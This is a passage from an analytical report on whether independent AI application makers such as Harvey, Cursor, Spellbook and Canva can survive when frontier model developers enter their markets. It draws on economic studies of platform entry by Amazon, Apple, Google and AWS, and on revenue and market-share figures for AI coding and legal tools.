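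Some of this scarcity may come from safety measures. According to 龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, the Trump administration pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to release some models in stages, with approval for each customer. Anthropic also weakened its Fable model on cybersecurity tasks. The companies do not have to weaken the models in the same way in their own applications.

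Withholding a model gives a developer an advantage only until a rival matches it, and the developer gives up API sales in the meantime. For a lasting benefit, it would have to stay ahead or win customers who remain after the lead has gone.

### Harvey's attempt to own its model

Large application makers can also try to build the scarce component, the model, themselves. Harvey sells AI tools to law firms and counts OpenAI among its investors. Its motive, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, is that each call to an outside model is "an invoice from a rival". Harvey has introduced Tenet, a model it trained from the open-weight Kimi K3 with the hosting firm Fireworks.

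Harvey trained Tenet, its version of Kimi K3, on about 1,750 practice tasks, according to its *Tenet Research Preview*. Each task had a short request from a law-firm partner, a file of client documents and an expert's marking scheme. The model searched the file and wrote the requested documents, which another model marked. Training rewarded answers that met more of the criteria, with some preference for short ones. The work used about 150 Nvidia processors for two months and no customer data. Plushcap's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work* reports that Tenet met every criterion in 19.7% of cases on Harvey's benchmark of long legal tasks, compared with 10.8% for the original Kimi K3.

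Tenet came first on Harvey's contracts benchmark and second on the broader one, so a specialist can get close to the frontier at a modest cost. But Tenet fell short on four tasks in five, which leaves a lot of room for a better general model to pull ahead. According to Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*, Harvey has already dropped one legal model after general models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic beat it, and turned to combining outside models with legal tools and document systems.

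The system around the model may be harder to overtake. In one of Harvey's tests, an AI system had to find the risks in a company's files before a merger. No frontier model or standard coding agent met more than 43.8% of the criteria. The open-weight GLM-5.2 met 46.1% in a harness that let it split the reading among helpers, and 60.1% after training in that harness. Harvey designed this test and sells the product, so the size of the gap deserves some caution, but Tenet also improved on Kimi K3 in other companies' benchmarks.

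Harvey also wants law firms to train and own models. In another experiment, a small model that had studied an invented firm's archive in advance found relevant past cases about as well as leading frontier models, at a tenth of the cost per query. A firm with such a model would have less reason to hand its archive to a frontier developer.

Tenet is still a research preview, and Harvey still sends work to outside models. Tenet is also built on a model from Moonshot, whose licence requires a separate agreement from firms that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in yearly revenue. Harvey's revenue is running at more than $350 million a year. If the licence covers its business, Harvey has exchanged some dependence on OpenAI for dependence on Moonshot. Cursor reduced its dependence in a similar way with Composer before it was sold to SpaceX.

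### What to expect if independent applications last

Application makers that own records or are accountable for results should keep their customers when contracts come up for renewal, even after a frontier developer offers a cheaper tool. Their spending on rented models should fall as a share of revenue, and each new model should let them sell more work. Sierra's growth is consistent with these predictions so far. Its annual recurring revenue passed $400 million in October 2026, less than three years after launch. Its $30 billion valuation is weaker evidence, because it mostly reflects investors' hopes.

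Taylor's forecast that developers would mostly keep to coding already looks doubtful, since Anthropic released legal tools in May 2026. The case for independence would be much weaker if law firms and insurers began leaving specialists for such tools, especially during the months when only the developer had its newest model. It would also be weaker if each new general model quickly overtook the specialists' own models, as happened to Harvey's first.

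Applications could also survive without keeping much of the profit. The full title of LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) includes the claim that "The AI Labs Get the Rent". Harvey and its Swedish competitor Legora might keep every client and still pay most of their revenue to their model suppliers. Rising model bills and shrinking margins at application makers would suggest this was happening, even if customer numbers held up.

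## What happened when earlier platforms entered their partners' markets

Economists have studied what happened when Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook began competing with firms that reached customers through them. Most of the outside firms were still there some months later, but the effects on them varied widely. The studies mostly track how the outside firms reacted, for example by updating their products less often, and few measure how much of a market the platform owner took.

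### Amazon chose products that were already selling

Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, recorded 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered on Amazon in June 2013, and checked them again in April 2014. By then, Amazon had begun to sell 4,852 of them itself, about 3%. It favoured products with high sales, good reviews and low shipping costs, and was not deterred by large numbers of existing sellers. It was less likely to start selling products whose sellers spent a lot of time answering customers' questions.

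To estimate the effect, Zhu and Liu paired each of these products with one that had looked equally likely to attract Amazon in 2013 but that Amazon had not entered. By 2014, the products Amazon had entered were selling better. Their sales-rank number, which is lower for products that sell more, was 57% below that of the comparison group. Prices were about the same, but buyers saved an average of $1.84 on shipping. The original sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to have dropped the product, although more than 40% of sellers in both groups had done so.

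Sellers also cut back on their other products. Zhu and Liu compared 954 sellers that Amazon had begun competing with to 1,527 that it had not, and the first group reduced the number of products it offered by 24.1% relative to the second. Amazon had entered only 1.6 products per seller on average, so these sellers seem to have lost interest in growing on Amazon at all.

The matching accounts only for what Zhu and Liu could observe. If Amazon picked products whose sales were about to rise, some of the increase would have happened anyway. The sales rank also includes Amazon's own sales, so it doesn't show how much the original seller lost. And Amazon was selling the identical product, which is rare in software.

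Zhu and Liu contrast Amazon with Intel, which usually avoided competing with firms that made devices for its processors. Those firms had to invest heavily in designs that worked only with Intel's chips, and might have stopped doing so if they had expected Intel to take the market. Amazon's sellers needed little more than an account and a product page, so Amazon risked less by discouraging them.

### App makers reacted before Google arrived

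Google and Apple often follow each other into new kinds of app. *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses* (Wen and Zhu, 2019) lists 31 cases between 2007 and 2015 in which Apple began to compete with outside app makers on the iPhone. Google entered the same area on Android in 84% of them, usually after Apple. Android app makers could therefore expect Google to enter their area if Apple had done so.

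Wen and Zhu studied three such cases: flashlights, podcast players and Guided Access, which locks a phone to a single app. They compared the threatened apps with others in the same categories whose makers faced no such threat. Innovation on the threatened apps fell by 5.1% and their prices rose by 1.8%. The makers shifted their effort elsewhere, releasing 4% more updates to their other apps and 3% to 10% more new apps. Makers of popular apps, however, innovated 7.8% more on the threatened app, perhaps to prepare for competition from Google or to interest it in buying them.

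These effects are small, and three simple utilities are limited evidence for a general claim. Some of the app makers probably sold iPhone versions too, so Apple's entry may have directly reduced their income, apart from any fear that Google would do the same. Wen and Zhu add that the public doesn't necessarily lose when developers work less on threatened apps, because many of those apps already did much the same thing.

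### Google Photos and Instagram drew attention to rival apps

Google launched Google Photos in May 2015 without advance notice. In *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2016) followed 1,266 photography apps and 5,700 entertainment apps on Android for three months before the launch and three months after. They identified major updates by searching release notes for words such as "new" and "feature". After the launch, a photography app's chance of a major update in a given month rose by 9.6 percentage points relative to that of an entertainment app.

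The 2018 journal version of *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* covers 6,620 apps and describes the effect as a 9.6% increase in likelihood, which makes it sound modest. In the draft's data, fewer than 2% of apps had a major update in an average month, so a rise of 9.6 percentage points means major updates became several times as common. A change that large within three months calls for some caution, especially because a footnote in the draft gives an average of one major update every two months, which is hard to reconcile with the monthly figure.

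Foerderer and colleagues think Google's launch increased people's interest in photography apps in general. After the launch, other developers' apps received more reviews, and their ratings did not fall. The apps that gained the most reviews were also the most likely to issue major updates. But major updates can prompt reviews, so the updates may have caused some of the increase.

Facebook bought Instagram in 2012. *Platform Integration and Demand Spillovers in Complementary Markets* (Li and Agarwal, 2017) found that Instagram's closer integration with Facebook raised demand for photo-sharing apps as a whole, though large rivals gained only slightly and small ones lost users. According to Texas McCombs' *How One App's Buyout Can Boost Competitors*, Instagram grew from 2.2 million users two months before the integration to 9.2 million two months after. Over the same period, its ten largest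 rivals together grew from 4.1 million users to 5.1 million, and the next ten lost a third of their users.

These are raw counts before and after the integration, and Instagram was already growing fast. They also show that a platform's own product can absorb most of a market while its rivals grow. The large rivals gained users, but Facebook's Instagram went from about 35% of the combined users of the eleven largest apps before the integration to about 64% afterwards.

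### Apple's entries kept new apps out

In *Sherlocking*, Leyden (2026) studied 22 markets that Apple entered between 2016 and 2021. App makers named the practice after Sherlock, an Apple search tool that took over the functions of an outside product called Watson. Leyden assigned apps to each market by how closely their descriptions resembled that of Apple's product, and used similar apps in Google's store as the comparison group. In the nine months after Apple's entry, about 22% fewer new apps appeared than he would have expected without it. The exit rate of existing apps did not change.

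Existing apps became 5.8 percentage points less likely to be free, and their average price rose by 42 cents. In the earlier example of a bundled editing tool, the independent firm had to cut its price, but most of these apps had been free. Leyden suggests that Apple's free product took the users least willing to pay, so an app maker could earn more by charging the rest.

When Apple built a function into the iPhone's operating system, the average price of outside apps rose by 59 cents, compared with 5 cents when it released a separate app. This fits envelopment theory in one respect, since a function every user already has puts more pressure on rivals than a product users must choose. But most of the price increase came from a few markets, and Leyden found no clear change in three-quarters of the markets.

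Apps that were moderately similar to Apple's product gained ratings faster after its entry, which suggests more demand, but the most similar apps saw no such gain and may have seen a loss. Leyden had no download or revenue figures, and his sample of existing apps included only those that stayed in the store throughout. An app can stay in a store long after most of its users have gone.

Other recent work suggests that the effect depends on who owns the platform. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Choosing Product Space*, grouped about 45,000 apps by the similarity of their descriptions and found that outside apps had more downloads where Apple offered its own app, and fewer where Google did. *App Store Marketplace Competition* (2023) reports the same difference. The finding for Google may be consistent with the Google Photos result, since app makers can issue more updates while losing users. Jamison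 and Yu suggest that Apple wants a wide choice of apps because it sells phones, while Google sells advertising and so competes for users' attention. Since both companies choose which markets to enter, the comparison may partly reflect differences between those markets.

It is also uncertain whether being larger helps a firm when a platform enters its market. After Facebook integrated Instagram, the larger apps gained. But Jamison and Yu cite a 2020 study by He and colleagues in which a Chinese e-commerce platform's entry reduced demand for outside retailers, and the larger retailers lost more.

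When a platform owner releases a competing app, app makers who also sell on another platform can shift their effort there. Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi (2024), in *Competing with the platform*, studied Apple's 2017 release of Files, a document management app. Makers who sold only through Apple worked harder on their competing apps, while those who also sold on Android shifted effort there. Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi stress that a platform owner differs from other new rivals because it also sets the rules of the market it enters.

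*Friends or foes?* (Zhu, 2019), a review of the earlier studies, concluded that both the motives for entry and its effects vary by setting. One of its examples is Meerkat, an app for broadcasting live video to one's Twitter followers. Meerkat disappeared after Twitter bought a competitor, Periscope, and cut off Meerkat's access to Twitter's data on who followed whom. Twitter combined entry with foreclosure, which most of the statistical studies do not isolate.

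### Amazon's cloud and the software it hosts

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents computing capacity to software companies and sells software that competes with theirs. Some of these companies had published their code under open-source licences, which let anyone run the software and charge for the service. AWS could therefore offer a managed version, which it installs, updates and backs up for the customer, without paying the company that wrote the software.

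Elasticsearch, a program for searching large collections of data, is the best-known case. Its maker, Elastic, sold support and its own hosted service. In 2015, AWS began selling a managed version called Amazon Elasticsearch Service, and Elastic sued over the name in 2019. In January 2021, Elastic announced that new versions would no longer be open source. Under the new terms, AWS could not sell them as a service unless it made a separate agreement with Elastic or published the code of the systems it used to run them. AWS developed the last open-source version into a separate product, OpenSearch. When Elastic added an open-source licence again in 2024, AWS customers already had an established alternative.

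The database company MongoDB made a similar change in October 2018. Three months later AWS introduced DocumentDB, a database that accepts many of the commands written for MongoDB. Redis, which makes a database for fast temporary storage, restricted its licence in March 2024. AWS, Google and others then backed Valkey, a free alternative based on the older Redis code. A restrictive licence could stop a cloud company from reselling new versions, but not from building on old code or writing a compatible product.

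Elastic and MongoDB still kept growing. Elastic reported revenue of $608 million for the year to April 2021 and $1.48 billion four years later. MongoDB's revenue rose from $267 million in the year to January 2019 to about $2 billion in the year to January 2025. Most of it now comes from Atlas, its managed service, which customers can run on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud. A company that uses several clouds can keep one database across all of them, which Amazon's DocumentDB does not offer.

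Snowflake never published its code, so AWS could not resell it. Snowflake sells a data warehouse, a system for analysing large amounts of business data. At first it ran only on AWS, which had a competing product called Redshift, but it later added Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Its revenue was $3.6 billion in the year to January 2025. AWS also gained from Snowflake's success, because Snowflake had agreed in 2020 to spend $1.2 billion on AWS over five years. *The Complementor's Dilemma*, by Liu, Hummel and colleagues, describes firms that grow on top of a powerful platform and may come to challenge it, and Snowflake is an example.

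Nobody knows how much Elastic or MongoDB would have earned if AWS had not entered their markets. Both were also successful enough to go public, and it is easy to overlook companies that did less well. Still, the two cases show that a specialist can grow for years while its host, which has lower costs, sells a rival product.

### Do platforms create kill zones?

A kill zone is a market so close to a large platform's business that investors won't fund start-ups in it. The economists Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales describe one way this could happen in *Kill Zone* (2020). If a new social network has better features than Facebook, but its potential users expect Facebook to buy it and adopt those features, they have little reason to go to the trouble of switching now. The start-up then attracts few early users, which lowers the price Facebook would pay for it, so investors put in less money. Kamepalli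 and colleagues found that venture investment in similar start-ups fell after major acquisitions by Facebook and Google.

The evidence, however, comes from only a handful of large acquisitions. Platforms also tend to buy companies in fashionable fields, where investment may later fall because the fashion has passed.

Studies of apps, which measure products rather than investment, find similar effects. *Competitors' Reactions to Big Tech Acquisitions* (Affeldt and Kesler, 2021) examined apps that Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft acquired between 2015 and 2019. After the acquisitions, competing apps in Google's store innovated less and fewer new apps entered, but prices did not seem to change. As in Wen and Zhu's study, the developers of competing apps moved some of their effort to apps that faced no such competitor. Leyden found a 22% fall in new apps, which shows that a platform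 owner can also deter newcomers by launching its own product.

Fewer newcomers does not necessarily mean less useful innovation. If ten teams would have built nearly the same app and two of them now build something else, users may be better off. The new apps in Leyden's study were rated 0.3 stars out of five higher on average, although most had no rating in their first month. The hope of being bought by a platform can attract investment, and it may be one reason makers of popular apps worked harder when Google threatened to enter their markets.

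*The entry-deterring effects of synergies in complementor acquisitions* (2024) finds that takeovers by firms that sell on a platform can keep newcomers away, just as takeovers by the platform's owner can. Takeovers by these sellers are also much more common. A fall in entry after a takeover may therefore occur because the acquirer has become a stronger competitor, whether or not it controls the platform.

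In AI, a kill zone would first appear as a shortage of funding for start-ups whose products are close to what frontier developers sell. Investors' enthusiasm for Sierra suggests that they did not see customer service as a kill zone in 2026, though a start-up with no customers yet might have found it harder than Sierra did to raise money.

### Which conditions carry over to AI

Outside firms did worst when the platform owner's product was a close substitute for their own. Amazon sold the same items as its outside sellers, and the apps most similar to Apple's product missed the gains that less similar apps made. Similarity probably matters more in AI, because an improved general model can become a closer substitute for dozens of applications at once, even if its developer never decided to enter their markets. An application that is different enough to be safe this year may therefore not stay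 that way.

Entry also had a larger effect when the platform distributed its product automatically, as the difference between Apple's built-in functions and its separate apps shows. A feature added to ChatGPT or Claude reaches existing subscribers in much the same way. But no AI assistant is in the position of iOS on an iPhone, where every user gets the feature and nobody can remove it. The effect should be strongest for applications whose customers nearly all pay for the same assistant, and much weaker for software that an insurer buys through a formal tender.

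Outsiders gained mainly where the owner's entry brought in new users. Many people on Facebook in 2012 had never used a photo-sharing app, and some of those who discovered Instagram then tried others. Similarly, a law firm that first hears of AI research tools from Anthropic may then consider Harvey's as well. This benefit should fade once most potential customers know what such tools do. It could also be smaller in AI from the start, since a phone user can install three free photo apps but a firm is unlikely to pay for three AI legal tools.

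The cloud companies' rivals were also protected by being able to run on several hosts. This protection carries over well to application makers that use AI models, since changing models is usually easier than moving a large database. But the same freedom removes one of Intel's reasons for restraint. Application makers invest little in work that depends on a single developer's model, so a developer has less investment to protect by promising to stay out of their markets. If it enters those markets, it risks losing the application makers' API business to a competitor.

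Snowflake's example offers limited reassurance to makers of AI applications. Like Netflix, Snowflake rented computing capacity from AWS but wrote its own software, whereas many AI applications rent the model that performs their main function. The comparison fits application makers that have their own model or have built systems that a new general model can't replace. The maker of an application that adds little to a rented model is more like an Amazon seller who has found a product people want but can't stop Amazon from stocking it.

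How a platform's owner makes money also seems to matter, though the evidence for this is weaker. Apple could sell more phones when outside apps did well, and AWS was paid whenever a Snowflake customer ran a query. Frontier developers also earn API fees when independent applications use their models. But people who predict absorption expect those fees to bring in almost no profit. If they are right, frontier developers will lose much less when an independent application fails than AWS would have.

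## What has happened to AI coding tools and other applications

When a frontier developer launches an application, it may take customers from the independent firms already in that market, or it may enlarge the market by attracting people who had never bought such a product. It may also replace only one feature of an independent product, so that customers keep the product but will no longer pay extra for that feature. Sales figures can help distinguish these outcomes. The most figures are available for coding tools, because frontier developers entered that market first.

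### From Copilot to Claude Code

GitHub launched Copilot in 2021, using a model from OpenAI to suggest the next few lines as a programmer typed. Cursor, an editor designed around AI, followed in 2023. Asplund, in *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, puts Copilot's annualised revenue at $400 million in November 2024, and says Cursor's grew from $1 million to $100 million in about a year. (Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing firm it is well above what the firm earned in the past year.)

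Cursor relied heavily on Claude. Schmalbach (2026), in *Did Anthropic Just Lose Its Biggest Customer?*, quotes Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger as saying of Anthropic in January 2025, "We are without a doubt their largest customer." At the time, Anthropic did not have enough processors for all of Cursor's requests. Schmalbach reports that Anthropic's two largest customers together supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue. This is more plausible than a report, repeated by the coding-agent tracker Amplifying, that Cursor alone once supplied 40% to 50%. The higher figure is hard to believe because Anthropic took in about $4.6 billion in 2025, while Cursor's own sales were running at only $1.2 billion a year at the end of 2025.

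Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025. OpenAI followed with two versions of Codex in April and May, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, and Google released Jules and Antigravity. These products are agents. A programmer assigns a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads the project, edits the files, runs the tests and returns the changes for review. Programmers who work this way have less use for suggestions while typing, so Claude Code partly replaced a feature that Copilot and Cursor had sold. Cursor then added its own agents and kept selling to the same people.

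### Why the published market shares disagree

The research firm CB Insights put sales of coding agents at about $4.2 billion a year in December 2025. AI Info Trend, in *Who Dominates the $4.2B Coding AI Agent Market?*, reports that Cursor and Claude Code each had about 24% of that, or roughly $1 billion. Brookings, citing CB Insights, reports that these two and Copilot are the market leaders, are about equal in size, and together hold more than 70% of the market.

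A month earlier, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 business decision-makers in the United States. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Menlo put Anthropic's share of the coding category at 54%, but PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) attributes that share to Claude Code. Treating the 54% and the later figure as one series would make it appear that Claude Code had lost more than half its share within a month.

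But Menlo counted models and CB Insights counted products. Suppose a bank pays $100 for Cursor, and Cursor pays Anthropic $70 of that to run Claude. In a count of products, the $100 goes to Cursor and nothing goes to Claude Code, while in a count of models the spending goes to Anthropic. Anthropic could therefore have 54% by model and 24% by product in the same month, and part of the gap would come from Claude running inside other firms' tools.

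Menlo Ventures' *Coding Market Share* put Claude's share of code generation at 42% in mid-2025 and OpenAI's at 21%. Claude's later rise to 54% needs some care in interpretation, because the earlier survey covered only 150 technical leaders and Menlo has invested in Anthropic. Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) lists Cursor, Windsurf and Claude Code together as applications that better models made possible. According to AI Info Trend's *Who Will Dominate the $10B Coding AI Agent Market in 2025?*, CB Insights combined published revenue with estimates.

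### Sales and use in 2026

Revenue by product is a better guide to whether Cursor lost customers. Sacra's *Cursor* gives estimates for the end of 2025 and for May 2026. *Cursor hits $2 billion in annual revenue as run rate doubles* (Çelebi, 2026) reports a figure from a Bloomberg source for the months in between.

| Date | Product | Annualised revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Copilot | $400 million | Asplund |
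| April 2025 | Cursor | $200 million | Asplund |
| End of 2025 | Cursor | $1.2 billion | Sacra |
| January 2026 | Codex | $1 billion | Asplund |
| February 2026 | Claude Code | $2.5 billion | Asplund |
| March 2026 | Cursor | $2 billion | Çelebi |
| May 2026 | Cursor | $4 billion | Sacra |

Claude Code overtook Cursor late in 2025, but Cursor's sales then more than tripled in five months. By May 2026, Cursor's sales rate had nearly reached CB Insights' December estimate for the whole market. New customers and heavier use more than made up for any business Cursor lost to Claude Code. Large companies supplied about 60% of Cursor's revenue, and they can easily pay for both products.

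Claude Code's revenue has probably grown far beyond its February figure. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's total annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion at the end of October 2026, and an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code the biggest cause of the company's growth.

Claude Code also leads in surveys of programmers. JetBrains (2026), which makes programming software, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. It found that 90% used coding agents at work at least once a week, and that they used Claude Code twice as often as Copilot, which had led for many years.

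Amplifying (2026) counts the changes that agents propose to public projects on GitHub. In its latest weekly count, Claude Code proposed 1.9 million, Codex 286,000 and Cursor's agents 107,000. These counts surely exaggerate Claude Code's lead in customers, because one unattended agent can propose hundreds of changes, most companies keep their code private, and Amplifying can count only the agents that label their work. Amplifying's count for Copilot's agent fell by 99% in four weeks, to 170. Amplifying treats that count as exact, but such a sudden fall looks more like a change in labelling than a loss of customers.

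The frontier AI developers' coding products mostly enlarged the market and took a large part of the growth. Copilot seems to have lost ground to them, at least in relative terms. There is little sign that Cursor lost customers before its sale, which makes the sale harder to explain.

### Why Cursor sold itself

Cursor struggled with the cost of serving its customers. Asplund puts its gross margin at about −20%, meaning it spent around $120 for every $100 of sales, before paying for research or offices. If that margin had held at May's level of sales, Cursor would have lost about $800 million a year on the service alone. Model bills were presumably a large part of the cost. Cursor paid Anthropic's price for each request to Claude, while Anthropic paid only the cost of running the model when Claude Code made the same request.

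In January 2026, Cursor made training its own models a priority. This required far more computing capacity, which SpaceX had through xAI. In April, SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion to work with it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026). In *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), PitchBook expected SpaceX to go ahead with the purchase only if their joint model looked able to rival Codex and Claude Code. Cursor was reportedly also raising $2 billion at a $50 billion valuation, so a lack of other funding does not explain the deal.

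In June, days after its own shares began trading, SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor for $60bn (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). The price was about 15 times Cursor's annualised revenue. When the sale closed in August, Cursor said SpaceX's processors would let it build stronger models that cost less to run.

This outcome partly supports the absorption argument. Contrary to a simple version of that argument, Cursor kept winning customers against products from Anthropic and OpenAI. But it could not make a profit from those customers while it paid other companies for so much of its product, and it became part of a company that trains models.

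The sale also changed what Cursor's customers could buy. Cursor's old $20 plan included some use of Claude and other outside models. On October 12, 2026, Cursor closed that plan to new subscribers and introduced plans that bundle Cursor with Grok and X Premium, the paid version of SpaceX's social network. Schmalbach explains that new customers on the $30 plan get a weekly Grok allowance but pay extra for every Claude request. The $8 plan offers only Grok. This is self-preferencing through price, and Schmalbach expects many users to stop choosing Claude because of it.

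OpenAI proposed to stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12 and to give it no new ones before then. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of use, and noted that Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. Cursor had attracted programmers partly by offering every leading model, but they now had strong reasons to use its owner's models.

By then, Anthropic could withstand losing some of Cursor's business. In August 2025, VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins* had warned of the company's dependence on Cursor and GitHub Copilot. In the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, no customer supplied more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue. SpaceX now competes with Anthropic in coding, buys Claude through Cursor, and rents computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

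Anthropic's accounts do not show whether its own applications are displacing its API business, as Nathan Lambert predicted they would. Usage-based sales made up 79% of revenue in those nine months, and subscriptions made up 21%. But large companies also pay by usage when their staff work with Claude, so the 79% probably includes both sales to application makers and sales to the customers those makers hope to serve.

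### Buying application makers

SpaceX bought a product with billions of dollars in sales, but other developers have mostly wanted people or technology. OpenAI was close to buying Windsurf, a smaller rival of Cursor, in April 2025, when Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude. In July, Google hired Windsurf's team, and Cognition, an independent firm that makes a coding agent called Devin, bought the company, including its product and customers. Cognition kept growing after the purchase. Asplund puts Windsurf's annualised revenue at $82 million that July and Cognition's at $492 million in April 2026.

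OpenAI's purchases in coding, personal finance and health also took it into new markets. An acquisition is little evidence of whether customers prefer the developer's product, because the customers come with the company, but it can still change who controls a market. If market shares were still what CB Insights reported for December 2025, products owned by Anthropic and SpaceX would together account for about 48% of sales of AI coding tools. Adding Microsoft, which owns Copilot and trains some of its own models, brings the total to more than 70%. The shares have changed since then, but Codex's growth makes it more likely that companies that train models hold most of the market.

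### Legal and financial software after the February plugins

Coding is unusual in that AI developers employ thousands of programmers who test their tools every day, and a computer can check much of the work. It is also a minority of the market. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimates that companies spent $19 billion on AI applications in 2025, and SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc?* cites Menlo's figure of $4 billion for coding, seven times the previous year's total.

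In February 2026, Anthropic released plugins that adapted Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, to legal and financial documents. Shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, the owner of the legal database LexisNexis, fell significantly. A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so it can drop before any customer leaves. If investors start to think a company has a one-in-five chance of losing half its future profits, its shares should fall by about 10% that day. Brookings thought the fall was probably an overreaction, since most law firms and banks would still want an outside supplier to check software they depend on.

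Neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis seems to have treated Anthropic only as a rival. Legal Geek's *AI game plans* reports that both companies announced around the end of March that they would connect their products to Claude, and called the arrangements partnerships. Thomson Reuters later reported that 32% of its contract value came from products with generative AI, which also suggests that its customers were buying its AI tools rather than leaving. But contracts for legal databases often last a year or more, so if customers decided to leave in February, the loss might not appear in sales until 2027.

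More AI developers have since entered the legal market. In September, OpenAI released Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6, with 26 plugins from legal software companies including Harvey, Legora, iManage and Thomson Reuters (Ambrogi, 2026, *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal*). Microsoft followed in October with more than 20 legal functions for its own assistant. *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes it as the fourth AI giant to enter the market in five months. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced further legal tools and connections to other software in *Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude* (2026).

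The plugins let a law firm keep paying for Thomson Reuters while its lawyers type their questions into ChatGPT. ChatGPT would then replace one feature of the Thomson Reuters product, the screen where lawyers do their work, but not the database. A customer who rarely sees the product may find it easier to replace, or may refuse a price rise.

The evidence on financial tools is thinner. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, Claude Enterprise users who do not write code spend under $75 a month on average. That would seem low if Claude had already replaced the main software of many analysts or lawyers, but the average includes people who use it only for emails.

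### Contract software grew alongside the newcomers

Spellbook sells software that drafts and reviews contracts inside Microsoft Word, so it competes with Anthropic's legal tools. Sacra's *Foundation Models Expand Legal Funnel* reports that publicity about Claude's legal plugin led more potential customers to request demonstrations from Spellbook. Lawyers tried a general assistant, and some then looked for a product with their firm's standard clauses, approvals and tracked changes. Instagram's larger rivals may have gained users in a similar way after Facebook integrated Instagram. However, Sacra's claim rests largely on an interview with Spellbook's chief executive, and it concerns requests for demonstrations rather than sales.

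Spellbook stayed in the market and, in June 2026, launched a new contract product that its chief executive called "bigger" than its first (McLauchlan, 2026, *Spellbook aims to write and renew the world’s contracts with AI*).

Anthropic may have lost more API revenue from Spellbook than Spellbook lost in revenue from customers. According to Sacra, Forbes reported in November that Spellbook had moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Claude for Legal entered contract review. OpenAI had its own legal product by then, so Spellbook was choosing between two competitors. Spellbook can switch models fairly easily because it tests them carefully. In a case study, Anthropic describes how Spellbook compares models, for example by running the same contract review ten times and checking whether a model raises the same issues each time.

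Other specialists have also reached a substantial size. YesPress' *AI Legal Tech Players Compared* (2026) lists more than 7,000 paying customers for LegalOn and over $200 million in annual recurring revenue for Ironclad. It does not compare growth before and after Anthropic's entry, so the frontier developers may still have slowed these firms' growth. It also reports that Harvey was valued at $11 billion in March, a month after Thomson Reuters' shares fell. The valuation shows that investors still had faith in specialists, but like the fall in shares, it is not direct evidence about customers.

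So far, legal software looks like a growing market in which developers have taken over some functions. The stronger test will come as the specialists' contracts expire and customers can compare the specialists' products with several developers' tools.

### Canva and the single poster

Canva, which makes design software, buys models from Anthropic. According to 龙, The Information named Canva in August 2026 as the latest customer whose main product competes with one of Anthropic's. Anthropic's Claude Design can produce prototypes, page layouts and branded material, and Claude can also make editable documents and slides in a conversation.

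Claude may now be enough for someone who needs a single poster, but a marketing team that keeps its templates, photographs and approved colours in Canva would give up more by leaving. Canva could keep most of its business customers but lose occasional users, or lose the chance to charge extra for generating a first draft. The report of a conflict gives no figures for lost customers or lost sales, so it shows only that Anthropic has entered Canva's market. If Claude is taking Canva's customers, cancellations should rise among paying teams. If it is only replacing a feature, those teams should stay, but Canva will have trouble selling them its own AI tools.

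## How a developer could disadvantage customers that compete with it

Canva, Spellbook and Harvey all compete with companies that supply their models. Such a supplier can win customers by building a better product, but it can also make its rivals' products worse by refusing to sell them a model or by serving them badly. Refusals usually become public because the application maker has to explain them to its users. Poor service is much harder to prove, and most claims about it are suspicions.

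### Contract terms and cut-offs

In March 2026, Brookings compared the terms on which the three largest developers sold access to their models. Google and OpenAI barred customers from using their services or output to develop competing models. Anthropic's broader terms barred customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service". Read literally, that covers every code editor that runs on Claude, since Anthropic sells Claude Code. Anthropic evidently doesn't apply it that way, because it went on supplying Cursor and Copilot after Claude Code appeared. But the makers of such products would have little protection if Anthropic started to.

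Windsurf, the coding tool that OpenAI was trying to buy, lost most of its supply of Claude in early June 2025. Brookings dates this to April, but The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) first appeared on June 4. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic gave less than five days' notice before cutting nearly all the Claude 3 capacity that Windsurf bought directly, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*. The American Bazaar reports that Windsurf had also lacked direct access to Claude 4 on the day that model launched, when Cursor, Devin and Copilot seemed to have it. Programmers could still use Claude Sonnet 4 in Windsurf with their own key from Anthropic.

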